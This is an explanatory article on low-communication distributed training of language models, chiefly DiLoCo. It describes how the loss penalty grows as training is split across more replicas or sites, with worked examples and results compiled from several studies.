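# How low-communication training degrades as the number of participating sites rises

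## How training is split across sites

Low-communication training is a family of methods for training one machine-learning model on several groups of chips that exchange data only occasionally. Ordinary training of a large language model synchronizes all its chips, often more than once a second, so the chips have to sit close together on fast links. *DiLoCo* (Douillard, Feng and colleagues, 2023) loosened that requirement for language models by having separate "islands" of hardware each train a full copy of the model for hundreds of steps and then merge their changes. The demand for such methods comes from the computing needs of language-model training, which increasingly exceed the capacity of a single site (Belilovsky, Horoi and colleagues, 2026, *How Inner Optimizers Shape Replica Scaling*).

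When more copies share the same total amount of training, the merged model tends to predict text less well. *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (Charles, Teston and colleagues, 2025) reports predictions about 1 to 4% worse with eight copies.

### A training step

A language model is a function with very many adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. It takes text, cut into tokens (words or pieces of words), and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The loss measures error as the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next, averaged over many tokens.

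*The Ultra-Scale Playbook*, an online guide to training on many chips, divides a training step into three parts. The forward pass runs a batch of text through the model to produce predictions. The backward pass computes the gradient, which has one number per weight that measures how fast the loss would rise if that weight increased slightly. An optimizer then uses the gradient to adjust each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. The simplest optimizer, stochastic gradient descent (SGD), multiplies the gradient by a small constant, the learning rate, and subtracts the result from the weights. Because a batch is a random sample of the data, its gradient is a noisy estimate of the true one. A larger batch reduces the noise but allows fewer steps on the same amount of text.

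Researchers judge the finished model by its validation loss, the loss on text kept out of training. Some papers instead report perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss. The largest synchronous model that Charles and colleagues fully tuned had 2.4 billion parameters and reached a loss of 2.326, which means it typically gave the correct next token a probability of about one in ten. Small percentage differences in loss matter because loss falls slowly as compute increases. In the same experiments, going from 1.3 to 2.4 billion parameters took about 3.4 times the compute and lowered the loss by 5.4%.

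### Synchronous training

The standard way to train on many chips is data parallelism, or synchronous training. Each chip, or group of chips, holds the same weights and processes its own slice of the batch. At the end of every step, the chips combine their gradients in an all-reduce, as *How to Parallelize a Transformer for Training* describes, so that they all apply the same update. The result equals one large step on the whole batch, so splitting the work does not change what the model learns.

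Synchronous training is hard to split across sites because it generates so much network traffic. A gradient has as many entries as the model has weights, so at two bytes per entry, a 10-billion-parameter model produces 20 gigabytes of gradient at every step. Charles and colleagues estimate that such a step takes 0.8 seconds. In their simulation, synchronous training of that model across datacenters needs a link of about 105 gigabits per second to keep the chips computing half of the time, and about 222 to keep them computing 95% of the time. Models are therefore usually trained on what *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (Horoi, Thérien and colleagues, 2026) describes as large clusters of tightly co-located accelerators on high-bandwidth links.

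### Local SGD

In local SGD, each worker trains its own copy of the model for several steps before the copies are averaged. Stich (2018) proved in *Local SGD Converges Fast and Communicates Little* that on convex problems (bowl-shaped ones, with no false minima) it converges at the same rate as ordinary SGD per gradient computed, with far fewer rounds of communication. Charles and colleagues trace the idea to 1993 work on parallel backpropagation. It became well known in 2017 as federated averaging, a way to train on data that never leaves people's phones.

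*Understanding Outer Optimizers in Local SGD* (Khaled, Kale and colleagues, 2025) describes the procedure in a form that extends directly to DiLoCo. Each replica (a copy of the model) starts from the shared weights and takes H steps of SGD. A second, outer optimizer then updates the shared weights, using the average of the replicas' accumulated changes as its gradient. If the outer optimizer is plain SGD with a learning rate of 1, the new shared weights are exactly the average of the replicas' weights, and the algorithm is local SGD. Any other outer optimizer gives a different algorithm with the same communication pattern.

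### DiLoCo line by line

DiLoCo keeps this pattern and uses a stronger optimizer at each level. One round runs as follows, where θ is the shared weights and M is the number of replicas.

1. Every replica copies the shared weights θ.
2. Each replica takes H inner steps. At each step it draws a batch from its own share of the data, computes a gradient and lets its inner optimizer, AdamW, update its own copy of the weights. Nothing passes between replicas during this time.
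3. Each replica m subtracts its new weights from the old shared ones: Δₘ = θ − θₘ. This difference is the pseudo-gradient (some papers write "outer gradient").
4. The replicas average their pseudo-gradients: Δ = (Δ₁ + … + Δ_M) / M.
5. The outer optimizer, SGD with Nesterov momentum, uses Δ to update θ.
6. The new θ goes back to every replica and the next round begins.

AdamW, the inner optimizer, keeps two running averages for each weight, one of recent gradients (m) and one of their squares (v). With g for the current gradient, it computes

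m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g  
v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)g²

and moves the weight against m / √v, times the learning rate. The constants β₁ and β₂, typically 0.9 and 0.95 to 0.99, set how slowly the averages forget. Division by √v makes the step nearly independent of the gradient's scale, so a weight whose gradients hover around 0.001 moves about as far as one whose gradients hover around 1. The W stands for weight decay, a slight shrinking of the weights at each step.

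The two running averages make up the inner optimizer's state, and in DiLoCo each replica keeps its own from round to round. Douillard and colleagues also tried synchronizing this state, but that tripled the data to transmit without significant improvement, so they left it local. After each averaging of the weights, a replica therefore resumes training with the shared weights but with optimizer state built only from its own batches.

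Nesterov momentum in the outer optimizer keeps a velocity, which is a sum of past averaged pseudo-gradients in which older ones count for less. The outer step combines this velocity with the newest pseudo-gradient, so steps grow larger in directions that recur from round to round. Douillard and colleagues compared several outer optimizers and found that Nesterov worked best, with an outer learning rate of 0.7 and a momentum of 0.9. In their tests, plain averaging did poorly and Adam was unstable. Khaled and colleagues wrote that, to their knowledge, nobody knew why Nesterov momentum helps here, and then proved a faster convergence rate for convex problems. Charles and colleagues note that the averaged pseudo-gradient is in general not the gradient of any function.

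The number of inner steps between exchanges, H, determines how much total traffic falls. Douillard and colleagues used H = 500, which meant an exchange every few minutes instead of every few hundred milliseconds. Charles and colleagues mostly used H = 30. In their simulation of the 10-billion-parameter model, H = 100 cuts the bandwidth needed to spend half the time computing from 105 gigabits per second to 1.4. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), a later Google paper, notes that peak traffic stays as high as before, because all the weights still cross the network at once when the replicas synchronize.

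### One round by hand

Suppose a model has a single weight, whose shared value is 10, and is trained on two replicas with H set to 2. Plain gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.5 replaces AdamW to keep the arithmetic short. The loss on each batch is half the squared distance between the weight and the best value for that batch, so the gradient is the weight minus that value.

| | Start | Best value, batch 1 | Gradient | After step 1 | Best value, batch 2 | Gradient | After step 2 | Pseudo-gradient |
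|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replica 1 | 10 | 2 | 8 | 6 | 4 | 2 | 5 | 10 − 5 = 5 |
| Replica 2 | 10 | 6 | 4 | 8 | 6 | 2 | 7 | 10 − 7 = 3 |

The averaged pseudo-gradient is 4. Local SGD subtracts all of it and arrives at 6, midway between 5 and 7. DiLoCo's outer optimizer starts with a velocity of zero, adds the 4, and in the usual implementation takes a step of 0.7 × (4 + 0.9 × 4) = 5.32, which puts the shared weight at 4.68. Both replicas start the next round from there. The outer optimizer keeps its velocity of 4 and carries 3.6 of it into the next round, regardless of the replicas' new updates.

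Synchronous training on the same four batches would average the gradients 8 and 4 and move the weight from 10 to 7, then average 3 and 1 and move it to 6. Local SGD reaches the same weight with one exchange instead of two. The results match because all the losses in this example have the same curvature and plain SGD's updates are proportional to the gradient. AdamW's updates are not. Belilovsky and colleagues note that with such an optimizer, the average of separate updates can differ from the update on the averaged gradient from the first step, even when the replicas start out identical and draw on the same kind of data.

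### Notation

Papers variously write the number of replicas as R or k and call a replica a "worker" or a "learner". The table gives the symbols used from here on, with values from Horoi and colleagues' smallest models at their default setting.

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| N | Model size in parameters | 178 million |
| D | Total training tokens, all replicas together | about 3.6 billion |
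| M | Number of replicas | 8 |
| H | Inner steps between two averagings | 30 |
| B | Global batch: tokens per step, all replicas together | 524,000 |
| B/M | Local batch: tokens per step in one replica | about 65,500 |

Training takes D/B steps, here about 6,800, or some 226 rounds of 30, and uses roughly 6ND arithmetic operations. Neither quantity depends on M, so if N, D and B stay fixed as replicas are added, the number of steps and the compute don't change, but the local batch shrinks. At 128 replicas, the most that Horoi and colleagues tried, the local batch is about 4,100 tokens, or two text sequences. A comparison that holds N and D fixed in this way is compute-matched. The loss penalty is the percentage by which the split run's final validation loss exceeds that of synchronous training. A DiLoCo run with M = 1 cannot serve as the synchronous baseline because it still takes an outer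 step every H steps, which Charles and colleagues found lowers the loss slightly even with no other replicas to average with.

### Twenty tokens per parameter

A fixed training budget can buy a large model trained briefly or a small one trained for longer. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, looked for the best balance by training over 400 models, from 70 million to 16 billion parameters. One of their three methods fits the final loss to the formula

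L(N, D) = E + a/N^α + b/D^β

where E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would incur, the second term is the cost of a finite model and the third the cost of finite training. Minimizing L while holding 6ND constant gives the best N and D for each budget. All three methods led to nearly the same advice: model size and tokens should grow in about equal proportion. For a model of 1 billion parameters the estimate was 20.2 billion tokens, hence the rule of about 20 tokens per parameter, often called "Chinchilla-optimal" after the model that tested it.

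Charles et al. and Horoi et al. both set D = 20N in their main experiments, so their results describe models trained at that ratio. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) found an optimum of 10 to 12 tokens per parameter, rather than 20, on other data. The rule also accounts only for training compute. Developers who expect heavy use of a model often train a smaller one on many more tokens, because a smaller model takes less compute to run.

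### Replicas and sites

A replica is a copy of the model, and a site is a physical facility. A replica can occupy any number of chips, which train synchronously with one another. One site may hold several replicas, as when an operator divides a large cluster so that a hardware failure stops only part of it. Two neighbouring sites could also share one replica if the link between them is fast enough. Much of the literature nonetheless treats replicas and sites as the same thing. Charles and colleagues, for instance, list the number of datacenters among the factors that determine M. The final loss depends on M, H, the batch sizes and the optimizers. If every replica waits for the others, distance affects only how long each exchange takes. Researchers can therefore use a single building to measure the penalty of training across a hundred sites. Horoi and colleagues ran most of their experiments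 on machines with four GPUs each.

The distinction matters for policy because a site cap limits the computing power of each facility, not of each replica. A run that needs 100 units of computing power would have to spread over at least four facilities under a cap of 25 units, and over at least 100 under a cap of 1. If each facility holds one replica, M is 4 under the first cap and 100 under the second, and any drop in model quality between those values is due to the stricter cap. Whether pooling many small facilities is markedly worse than pooling a few large ones depends on how the loss penalty grows with M and how far better methods can limit it.

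## Three ways to add a replica, and why their results disagree

Douillard and colleagues reported in 2023 that their language model improved as they raised the number of replicas from 1 to 16, with little change from there to 64. Koneputugodage, Ajanthan and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Gossip DiLoCo*, found that theirs got worse when they went from 8 replicas to 16. Both groups ran DiLoCo with the same inner and outer optimizers. The results differ because a change in M always forces a change in something else. If b is the local batch and T is the number of steps each replica takes, the total number of training tokens is

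D = M × b × T

When M rises from 1 to 8, D grows eightfold ("growing budget"), T falls to an eighth ("fewer steps"), b falls to an eighth ("split batch"), or some mixture of these occurs. The table shows the three cases for a model with 1 billion parameters that a single replica trains on 20 billion tokens.

| | Start (M = 1) | Growing budget (M = 8) | Fewer steps (M = 8) | Split batch (M = 8) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
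| Total tokens | 20 billion | 160 billion | 20 billion | 20 billion |
| Tokens per replica | 20 billion | 20 billion | 2.5 billion | 2.5 billion |
| Steps per replica | 40,000 | 40,000 | 5,000 | 40,000 |
| Local batch (tokens) | 500,000 | 500,000 | 500,000 | 62,500 |
| Global batch (tokens) | 500,000 | 4 million | 4 million | 500,000 |
| Outer steps at H = 100 | 400 | 400 | 50 | 400 |
| Total compute (operations) | 1.2 × 10²⁰ | 9.6 × 10²⁰ | 1.2 × 10²⁰ | 1.2 × 10²⁰ |

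### Growing budget

In the growing-budget design, each new replica brings its own hardware and processes its own full share of data. This measures what a developer with one site gains by adding another.

The first DiLoCo experiments took this form. Douillard and colleagues trained a model of 150 million parameters normally for 24,000 steps, then copied it to as many as 64 replicas. Each replica trained for another 64,000 steps on batches of 512 sequences of 1,024 tokens, with H = 500. In one version, each replica trained on a random share of the text, and in the other, on a cluster of similar documents.

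| Replicas | Tokens after the copying | Perplexity, random shares | Perplexity, clustered shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34 billion | 16.23 | 16.23 |
| 4 | 134 billion | 15.23 | 15.18 |
| 8 | 268 billion | 15.08 | 15.02 |
| 16 | 537 billion | 15.02 | 14.91 |
| 64 | 2,147 billion | 14.95 | 14.96 |

Most of the gain came with the first four replicas. Going from 8 to 64 replicas multiplied the compute by eight but lowered perplexity by only 0.13 with random shares and 0.06 with clustered ones. Douillard and colleagues listed diminishing returns beyond 8 replicas as a limitation of the method. They also contrasted their results with earlier work on image classification, in which local SGD did worse with 16 or more replicas.

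Because the budget grows with M, this table can't show how much splitting the training across replicas worsens perplexity, but another of their runs gives an idea. A single copy trained for eight times as many steps, and so with the same compute as eight replicas, reached a perplexity of 14.72. That is better than eight replicas (15.02) and better than 64, which used about eight times as much compute. The single copy would have needed eight times as long to train, and the reason to use replicas is to avoid that delay.

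The paper's claim that DiLoCo matches synchronous training rests on a different baseline, a synchronous run with an eightfold batch, which reached 15.30. That batch held about 4.2 million tokens, a lot for such a small model. Charles and colleagues later found that doubling or quadrupling the batch greatly harmed synchronous training but had little effect on DiLoCo with one replica, so a large-batch baseline is fairly easy for DiLoCo to match. Douillard and colleagues themselves attributed the lost efficiency to outer updates with "effectively too large a batch size", and warned that simply shrinking the batch would destabilize the replicas.

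### Why extra replicas help little early in training

Jaghouar, Ong and Hagemann (2024), in *OpenDiLoCo*, repeated the experiment with a 150-million-parameter model of a slightly different architecture, this time training it from scratch. After 88,000 steps, eight DiLoCo replicas reached a perplexity of 13.73, compared with 16.17 for a single replica with the ordinary batch size and 13.68 for synchronous training with eight times that batch size. DiLoCo roughly matched the synchronous run only at the end of training.

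Jaghouar and colleagues then varied the number of replicas in shorter runs with H = 50. At any given number of steps per replica, more replicas meant lower perplexity. But when they plotted the same runs against the total steps of all replicas, which approximates total compute, runs with several replicas started out less efficient than a single machine. Eight replicas trained for 44,000 steps did significantly worse than synchronous training with the same number of total steps, so they judged four replicas more efficient for a run of that length.

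A single-weight model like the one used earlier shows why. The weight starts at 10, the learning rate is 0.5, and this time every batch has the same best value, 4. Two steps take a replica from 10 to 7 and then to 5.5. Eight replicas all arrive at 5.5, so their average is also 5.5, the same value one replica would reach alone. One replica that took all 16 steps in sequence would end within 0.0001 of 4.

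Late in training, however, the weight is already near its best value, and random differences between batches push each replica a little to one side or the other. If those errors are independent, averaging eight replicas reduces their typical size by a factor of about 2.8, the square root of 8. Extra replicas mainly reduce noise, which limits progress only once the model has made the large, obvious improvements.

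*High dimensional theory of two-phase optimizers* (Agarwala, 2026) derives this division for linear regression with plain SGD as both the inner and outer optimizer. The expected change in error over a round is the sum of a progress term and a noise term. When the local batch size is constant, M divides the noise term and doesn't appear in the progress term.

In their 2023 experiments, Douillard and colleagues also directly compared their usual procedure, in which one copy trains alone for the first 24,000 steps, with a run that used eight replicas from the first step. The eight replicas processed about 88 billion more tokens over those early steps, yet final perplexity was about 0.1 worse. After the initial phase, the timing of the extra replicas mattered much less. A run that switched from four replicas to eight halfway through ended about as well as one that switched from eight to four.

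### Fewer steps

The fewer-steps design measures how much quality a developer loses by using several sites to finish a given amount of training sooner. Every replica keeps its full local batch, but the run ends once the replicas have together processed the original number of tokens.

Douillard, Donchev and colleagues (2025), in *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication*, tested a variant of DiLoCo that exchanges the weights in pieces while training continues. Unlike the 2023 paper, they kept the total number of tokens constant as they added replicas. For a 1-billion-parameter model with H = 100, they raised M from 2 to 4, which doubled the global batch and halved the number of steps.

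| Total tokens | Synchronous loss | Loss, M = 2 | Loss, M = 4 | Rise from M = 2 to M = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 billion | 2.67 | 2.66 | 2.73 | 2.6% |
| 100 billion | 2.52 | 2.51 | 2.54 | 1.2% |
| 250 billion | 2.45 | 2.45 | 2.47 | 0.8% |

Training with four replicas was roughly twice as fast, and the sites exchanged half as much data in total. Quality also dropped on HellaSwag, a test in which the model picks the most sensible continuation of a passage. Accuracy fell from 42.1% to 38.9% at 25 billion tokens and from 54.2% to 52.2% at 250 billion. The rise in loss shrank as the token budget grew, which is consistent with a shortage of steps causing it, because halving the number of steps matters less in a run that has many.

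The obvious remedy is to take larger steps. Jovanović, Iacob and colleagues (2026), in *DistP*, explain why it doesn't fully work when the inner optimizer is Adam (AdamW without weight decay). They follow two quantities. One is the noise in a replica's path, ησ, where η is the inner learning rate and σ is the noise in the gradient of a local batch. The other is the effective length of training, Tη². Suppose M rises from 1 to 8 at a constant local batch, so that T falls to an eighth:

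- At the same learning rate, the noise stays the same but the effective length falls to an eighth.
- With a learning rate √8 ≈ 2.8 times as high, the effective length recovers but the noise is 2.8 times as large.

No single learning rate preserves both. Synchronous training avoids this conflict because an eightfold batch reduces σ by a factor of 2.8 at every step, so a learning rate 2.8 times as high restores both quantities. Replicas average out the noise only at the end of a round, and until then each one trains on gradients as noisy as before. In tests on a 162-million-parameter model with plain averaging, Jovanović and colleagues found that the best learning rate rose with the square root of the local batch but did not change when they added replicas.

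The same argument helps explain OpenDiLoCo's slow start. Synchronous training can use a larger batch to take larger steps and so progress faster from the beginning, but adding replicas doesn't allow larger steps.

### Split batch

The split-batch design keeps both the total tokens and the global batch constant, so each replica trains on smaller and therefore noisier batches.

Koneputugodage and colleagues tested both this design and the fewer-steps design with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, 10 billion tokens and H = 100. They went from 8 replicas to 16 under each design and trained a synchronous baseline for each setup. The last column gives the loss penalty, calculated from their perplexities.

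| Setup | Global batch (sequences) | Local batch (sequences) | Steps | Synchronous perplexity | DiLoCo perplexity | Loss penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 replicas | 512 | 64 | about 19,000 | 17.53 | 18.65 | 2.2% |
| 16 replicas, split batch | 512 | 32 | about 19,000 | 17.22 | 19.99 | 5.2% |
| 16 replicas, fewer steps | 1,024 | 64 | about 9,500 | 18.17 | 20.91 | 4.8% |

At 16 replicas, the fewer-steps run ended with a perplexity 0.92 higher than the split-batch run. Their synchronous baselines, which were not split into replicas, differed by 0.95. So in this experiment, the fewer-steps design did worse than the split-batch design because of its larger batch and fewer steps, which also hurt synchronous training.

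These figures come from single runs at unchanged learning rates. The two synchronous runs with a batch of 512 should in principle have given the same result, but they differ by 0.31, so gaps of a few tenths are weak evidence. The increase from 18.65 to 19.99 is much larger. *LACCO*, a 2026 paper on overlapping communication with training, reports the same trend in a smaller model. With the global batch held constant, DiLoCo's loss rose from 2.941 at 2 replicas to 3.143 at 16.

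Agarwala's formula for the noise shows how more replicas can help in the growing-budget design and hurt in this one. The noise in a round is a sum of terms numbered s = 1, 2, …, H. As M and the local batch b vary, term s is proportional to

ν²η²ˢ / (M bˢ)

where ν is the outer learning rate. If b stays constant, every term shrinks as M grows. In the split-batch design b equals B/M, and the expression becomes

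Mˢ⁻¹ ν²η²ˢ / Bˢ

The first term no longer depends on M. Going from 1 replica to 8 multiplies the second term by 8 and the third by 64. These higher terms describe noise that builds on noise from earlier steps in the round, before averaging can reduce it. Agarwala proved that the extra noise slows learning when the loss curves about equally in all directions. The analysis leaves out AdamW and outer momentum, so it explains the direction of the effect in DiLoCo but can't predict its size.

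For a developer who must divide a given pool of computing power among sites, the split-batch design gives the cleanest measurement. Its synchronous baseline is the same for every M, so any rise in loss must come from training the replicas separately and then merging them. Additional data can hide that rise in the growing-budget design, while a larger global batch adds to it in the fewer-steps design.

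Holding B constant also distorts the comparison. Charles and colleagues found that the best global batch for DiLoCo increases with M, so a batch chosen for one or two replicas puts runs with more replicas at a disadvantage. A fairer test keeps the model and total tokens the same but uses the best batch for each M.

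## Measured loss from two replicas to 128

Charles and colleagues trained models of seven sizes, from 35 million to 2.4 billion parameters, on C4, a large collection of cleaned web text. At each size they compared DiLoCo on 1, 2, 4 and 8 replicas with synchronous training. Every run of a given size processed the same number of tokens, about 20 per parameter, and H was 30 throughout.

They also searched for the best settings separately for each combination of model size and M. The search covered learning rates spaced a factor of √2 apart, batch sizes spaced a factor of 2 apart and, for DiLoCo, five outer learning rates from 0.2 to 1.0. If the best learning rate or batch size lay at the edge of its range, they widened the range. Searching separately matters because the best settings depend on M. For example, more replicas called for a larger outer learning rate, so a value chosen for two replicas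 would have made eight look worse than necessary.

The table shows four of the seven sizes, with the loss penalty in brackets.

| Loss by model size | 35 million | 180 million | 550 million | 2.4 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synchronous | 3.485 | 2.950 | 2.653 | 2.326 |
| DiLoCo, M = 1 | 3.482 (−0.1%) | 2.943 (−0.2%) | 2.645 (−0.3%) | 2.317 (−0.4%) |
| DiLoCo, M = 2 | 3.508 (+0.7%) | 2.957 (+0.3%) | 2.657 (+0.2%) | 2.323 (−0.1%) |
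| DiLoCo, M = 4 | 3.554 (+2.0%) | 2.981 (+1.1%) | 2.673 (+0.7%) | 2.332 (+0.3%) |
| DiLoCo, M = 8 | 3.621 (+3.9%) | 3.019 (+2.3%) | 2.698 (+1.7%) | 2.351 (+1.1%) |

Using two replicas raised loss by less than 1% at every model size, and using eight raised it by between 1.1% and 3.9%. For any given number of replicas, the increase was smaller in larger models. The paper lists 70 million training tokens for the smallest model, which looks like a misprint, because 20 tokens per parameter would be 700 million. That model's losses fit the trend of the larger ones, which suggests that it trained on the full 700 million.

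### Why one replica can beat synchronous training

A single DiLoCo replica differs from synchronous training only in its outer step, but it reached a lower loss at all seven model sizes. Charles and colleagues describe this setup as a variant of Lookahead, a 2019 method that runs an ordinary optimizer for several steps from a saved copy of the weights and then moves the saved copy part of the way towards the result. DiLoCo adds Nesterov momentum to that move.

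The outer momentum covers many more training steps than AdamW's momentum does. AdamW's running average of gradients, with β₁ at 0.9, covers about the last 10 steps. Horoi and colleagues got the best results for one replica of a 178-million-parameter model with an outer momentum of 0.8 and an outer learning rate of 0.5. At H = 30, that momentum covers about the last five rounds, or 150 steps.

With these settings, if a weight changes by the same amount in every round, the outer steps grow to 2.5 times the size of that change. If the change reverses direction every round, the outer steps settle at 0.72 times its size. The outer optimizer therefore speeds up steady progress and damps back-and-forth movement.

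An experiment by Horoi and colleagues supports the idea that momentum is responsible. Their synchronous run ended at a loss of 2.881, and one replica with outer momentum ended at 2.869. When they removed the momentum and retuned the remaining settings, one replica ended at 2.887, slightly worse than synchronous training.

The loss penalty therefore combines a small reduction from the outer optimizer with an increase from splitting the run. At 2.4 billion parameters, the loss with two replicas was 0.1% below the synchronous baseline but 0.3% above the single replica. Two replicas did worse than one at all seven model sizes, which is consistent with Agarwala's noise formula.

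A developer with one large site could also use an outer optimizer, so a single DiLoCo replica is arguably the fairer baseline for measuring the penalty of using several sites. The choice of baseline matters most for two or four replicas, where the penalty is small. In these experiments, it changes the result by at most about 0.4 percentage points.

### From eight replicas to 128

Horoi and colleagues extended the measurements to 128 replicas. They report that earlier studies had stopped at about 16 to 20. They trained models of 178 million and 512 million parameters on DCLM, another large set of filtered web text, again with 20 tokens per parameter and H = 30.

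Their search for good settings was narrower in some respects. They kept the global batch at about 524,000 tokens for the smaller model and 2 million for the larger one at every replica count. For the smaller model, they tuned the inner learning rate, outer learning rate and outer momentum at each M. For the larger model, they reused the outer settings and tuned only the inner learning rate.

In the table, "added" is the percentage-point increase in the penalty from the row above. The synchronous baselines are 2.881 for the smaller model and 2.633 for the larger.

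| Replicas | Loss, 178M | Penalty | Added | Loss, 512M | Penalty | Added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.869 | −0.4% | | 2.630 | −0.1% | |
| 2 | 2.882 | 0.0% | 0.5 | 2.639 | +0.2% | 0.3 |
| 4 | 2.911 | +1.0% | 1.0 | 2.653 | +0.8% | 0.5 |
| 8 | 2.950 | +2.4% | 1.4 | 2.675 | +1.6% | 0.8 |
| 16 | 3.005 | +4.3% | 1.9 | 2.706 | +2.8% | 1.2 |
| 32 | 3.077 | +6.8% | 2.5 | 2.767 | +5.1% | 2.3 |
| 64 | 3.195 | +10.9% | 4.1 | 2.863 | +8.7% | 3.6 |
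| 128 | 3.355 | +16.5% | 5.6 | out of memory | | |

The two studies agree closely where they overlap. With eight replicas, Charles and colleagues measured a penalty of 2.3% at 180 million parameters, and Horoi and colleagues measured 2.4% at 178 million. At 550 million and 512 million parameters, the penalties were 1.7% and 1.6% respectively. The results for one, two and four replicas also differ by no more than about 0.2 percentage points.

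This agreement is informative because the experiments had little in common beyond the algorithm. The first group, at Google, ran its own code on TPUs. The second, at a university, ran different code on Nvidia GPUs, with different text and a different β₂ in AdamW. The first group also chose the best global batch for each M, while the second kept it constant. So a constant batch does not seem to have distorted the penalty much up to eight replicas. Nobody has made the same comparison at 64 or 128 replicas, where each replica's share of the batch is far smaller.

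Belilovsky and colleagues later repeated the measurements from 8 replicas upwards, with the same model sizes, data and global batches. They also raised AdamW's β₂ as they added replicas. The smaller model's penalty was 2.5% at 8 replicas and 11.4% at 64. The larger model's penalty was 8.9% at 64 replicas and 11.8% at 96, a replica count the earlier paper had not covered.

The repetition shows that the results are reproducible, but it is not an independent check because the two papers share three authors. Both papers trained the 512-million-parameter model synchronously, and their losses of 2.633 and 2.646 differ by 0.5%, which gives a sense of the margin of error. Penalties of a few tenths of a percent, such as those for two replicas, are therefore too small to interpret with confidence, but penalties of 9% or 16% are far outside that margin.

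### Each doubling costs more than the last

In Horoi and colleagues' results, each doubling of the number of replicas raised the penalty by more than the previous doubling did. For the smaller model, the penalty rose by 2.8 percentage points over the three doublings from 1 replica to 8, and by another 14.1 points over the four from 8 to 128.

The same pattern already appears below eight replicas. In Charles and colleagues' results, each doubling raised the loss by more than the one before at six of the seven model sizes. The exception is the 1.3-billion-parameter model, whose loss rose by 0.013 from one replica to two and by 0.008 from two to four, differences small enough to be noise.

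Results from a few replicas underestimate how much the loss rises with many. The simplest formula that Charles and colleagues fitted to their runs assumes that each doubling of the number of replicas raises the loss by the same proportion, about 0.8%. Extended to 128 replicas, the formula predicts a loss about 6% higher than with one replica. Horoi and colleagues measured a loss 17% higher.

The penalty nevertheless grows more slowly than the number of replicas. From eight replicas upwards, doubling their number multiplied the penalty by between 1.5 and 1.8. For the smaller model, each added replica raised the penalty by an average of about 0.24 percentage points between 8 and 16 replicas, but by only about 0.09 between 64 and 128.

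Better settings might flatten the curve somewhat. Horoi and colleagues tried outer momentum values from 0.6 to 0.9, and 0.9 worked best at every M from 8 upwards, so a higher value might have done better.

*LACCO* used the same learning rates for every M, with a 134-million-parameter model and H = 30. Going from 8 replicas to 16 raised the loss by 3.8%, about twice the 1.9% that Horoi and colleagues measured after tuning each case separately. The difference in tuning may explain only part of the gap, because model size and data also differed.

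### Less frequent averaging

In all these measurements, the replicas synchronize every 30 steps (H = 30), which is frequent for training across distant sites. The original DiLoCo experiments used H = 500. Horoi and colleagues tested longer intervals with the 178-million-parameter model on eight replicas, retuning the settings for each H.

| Inner steps (H) | Loss | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 2.950 | +2.4% |
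| 60 | 2.957 | +2.6% |
| 120 | 2.976 | +3.3% |
| 240 | 3.008 | +4.4% |

Averaging one-eighth as often raised the penalty by 2.0 percentage points. Doubling the replicas from 8 to 16 at H = 30 raised it by about the same amount, to a final loss of 3.005. At this scale, a developer who lengthens the gaps between averaging steps can cut traffic by a much larger proportion than quality falls. All the runs with more than eight replicas used H = 30, so they do not show whether long gaps do more damage when there are many replicas.

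### Sixteen replicas and 15 billion parameters

In *MuLoCo*, Thérien, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained the largest model tested on 16 replicas. Their paper is mainly about a different inner optimizer, but it includes many runs with standard DiLoCo. They trained models from 150 million to 3.1 billion parameters on up to 16 replicas, tuning the batch size and inner learning rate for each M. They then estimated good settings for a 15-billion-parameter model and trained it on 305 billion tokens with H = 30.

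| 15-billion-parameter model | Loss | MMLU | Average of seven tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synchronous | 1.8873 | 57.20% | 66.18% |
| DiLoCo, 1 replica | 1.8914 | 59.80% | 66.94% |
| DiLoCo, 16 replicas | 1.9062 | 54.15% | 65.68% |

The penalty with 16 replicas was 1.0%, compared with 2.8% and 4.3% for the two much smaller models that Horoi and colleagues trained. This fits the trend towards smaller penalties in larger models, but the exact figure is uncertain because Thérien and colleagues did not have the resources to search for the best settings at this size. With one replica, the final loss was 0.2% above that of the synchronous run, although one replica had done better than synchronous training in most smaller-scale comparisons. Imperfect settings may well have moved these results by a few tenths of a percent.

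With 16 replicas, the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on school, university and professional subjects, fell by about three percentage points, but scores on three of the other six tests rose and the average fell by only half a point. The single-replica model scored higher than the synchronous one on MMLU despite its slightly higher loss. Small differences in loss therefore do not reliably predict how well a model performs at any one skill.

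*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* reports another large test, with a modified form of DiLoCo. Its researchers used eight replicas to train a model of 5 billion parameters on 1 trillion tokens, ten times the usual 20 tokens per parameter. The model did about as well as a synchronously trained one on tests of text and image understanding. This is good evidence about training with eight replicas, but little evidence about training with 64 or 128.

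Above 16 replicas, the only measurements are validation losses for models of up to 512 million parameters. None of these studies tested whether training on 64 or 128 replicas harms particular skills, such as recalling facts, more than the validation loss would suggest. The training runs were also small by commercial standards. The 512-million-parameter model was trained on about 10 billion tokens, while Thérien and colleagues put the largest existing runs at 10 to 40 trillion, roughly 1,000 to 4,000 times as many.

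Experiments that train a given model for longer have used only a few replicas. Charles and colleagues trained models on 4 and 16 times the usual number of tokens, with up to four replicas and without retuning the settings. The differences between DiLoCo and synchronous training remained small compared with the effects of model size and extra data.

The models in these comparisons were also all dense, meaning that every token passes through all the weights. In a mixture-of-experts model, a common design for large language models, each token passes through only some of the weights. Charles and colleagues simulated the network traffic for a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters but did not train one. Thérien and colleagues cite work in which DiLoCo with a single replica sped up the training of such models. That result concerns the benefit of the outer optimizer and does not show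 how much quality a mixture-of-experts model loses when several replicas share the work.

### What a 1% rise in loss means

For the 178-million-parameter model, a 1% rise in loss is about 0.029, which lowers the probability that the model typically gives the correct next token from about 5.6% to 5.4%. Some of the loss is unavoidable because text is never fully predictable, so the increase is more than 1% of the loss that training can still reduce.

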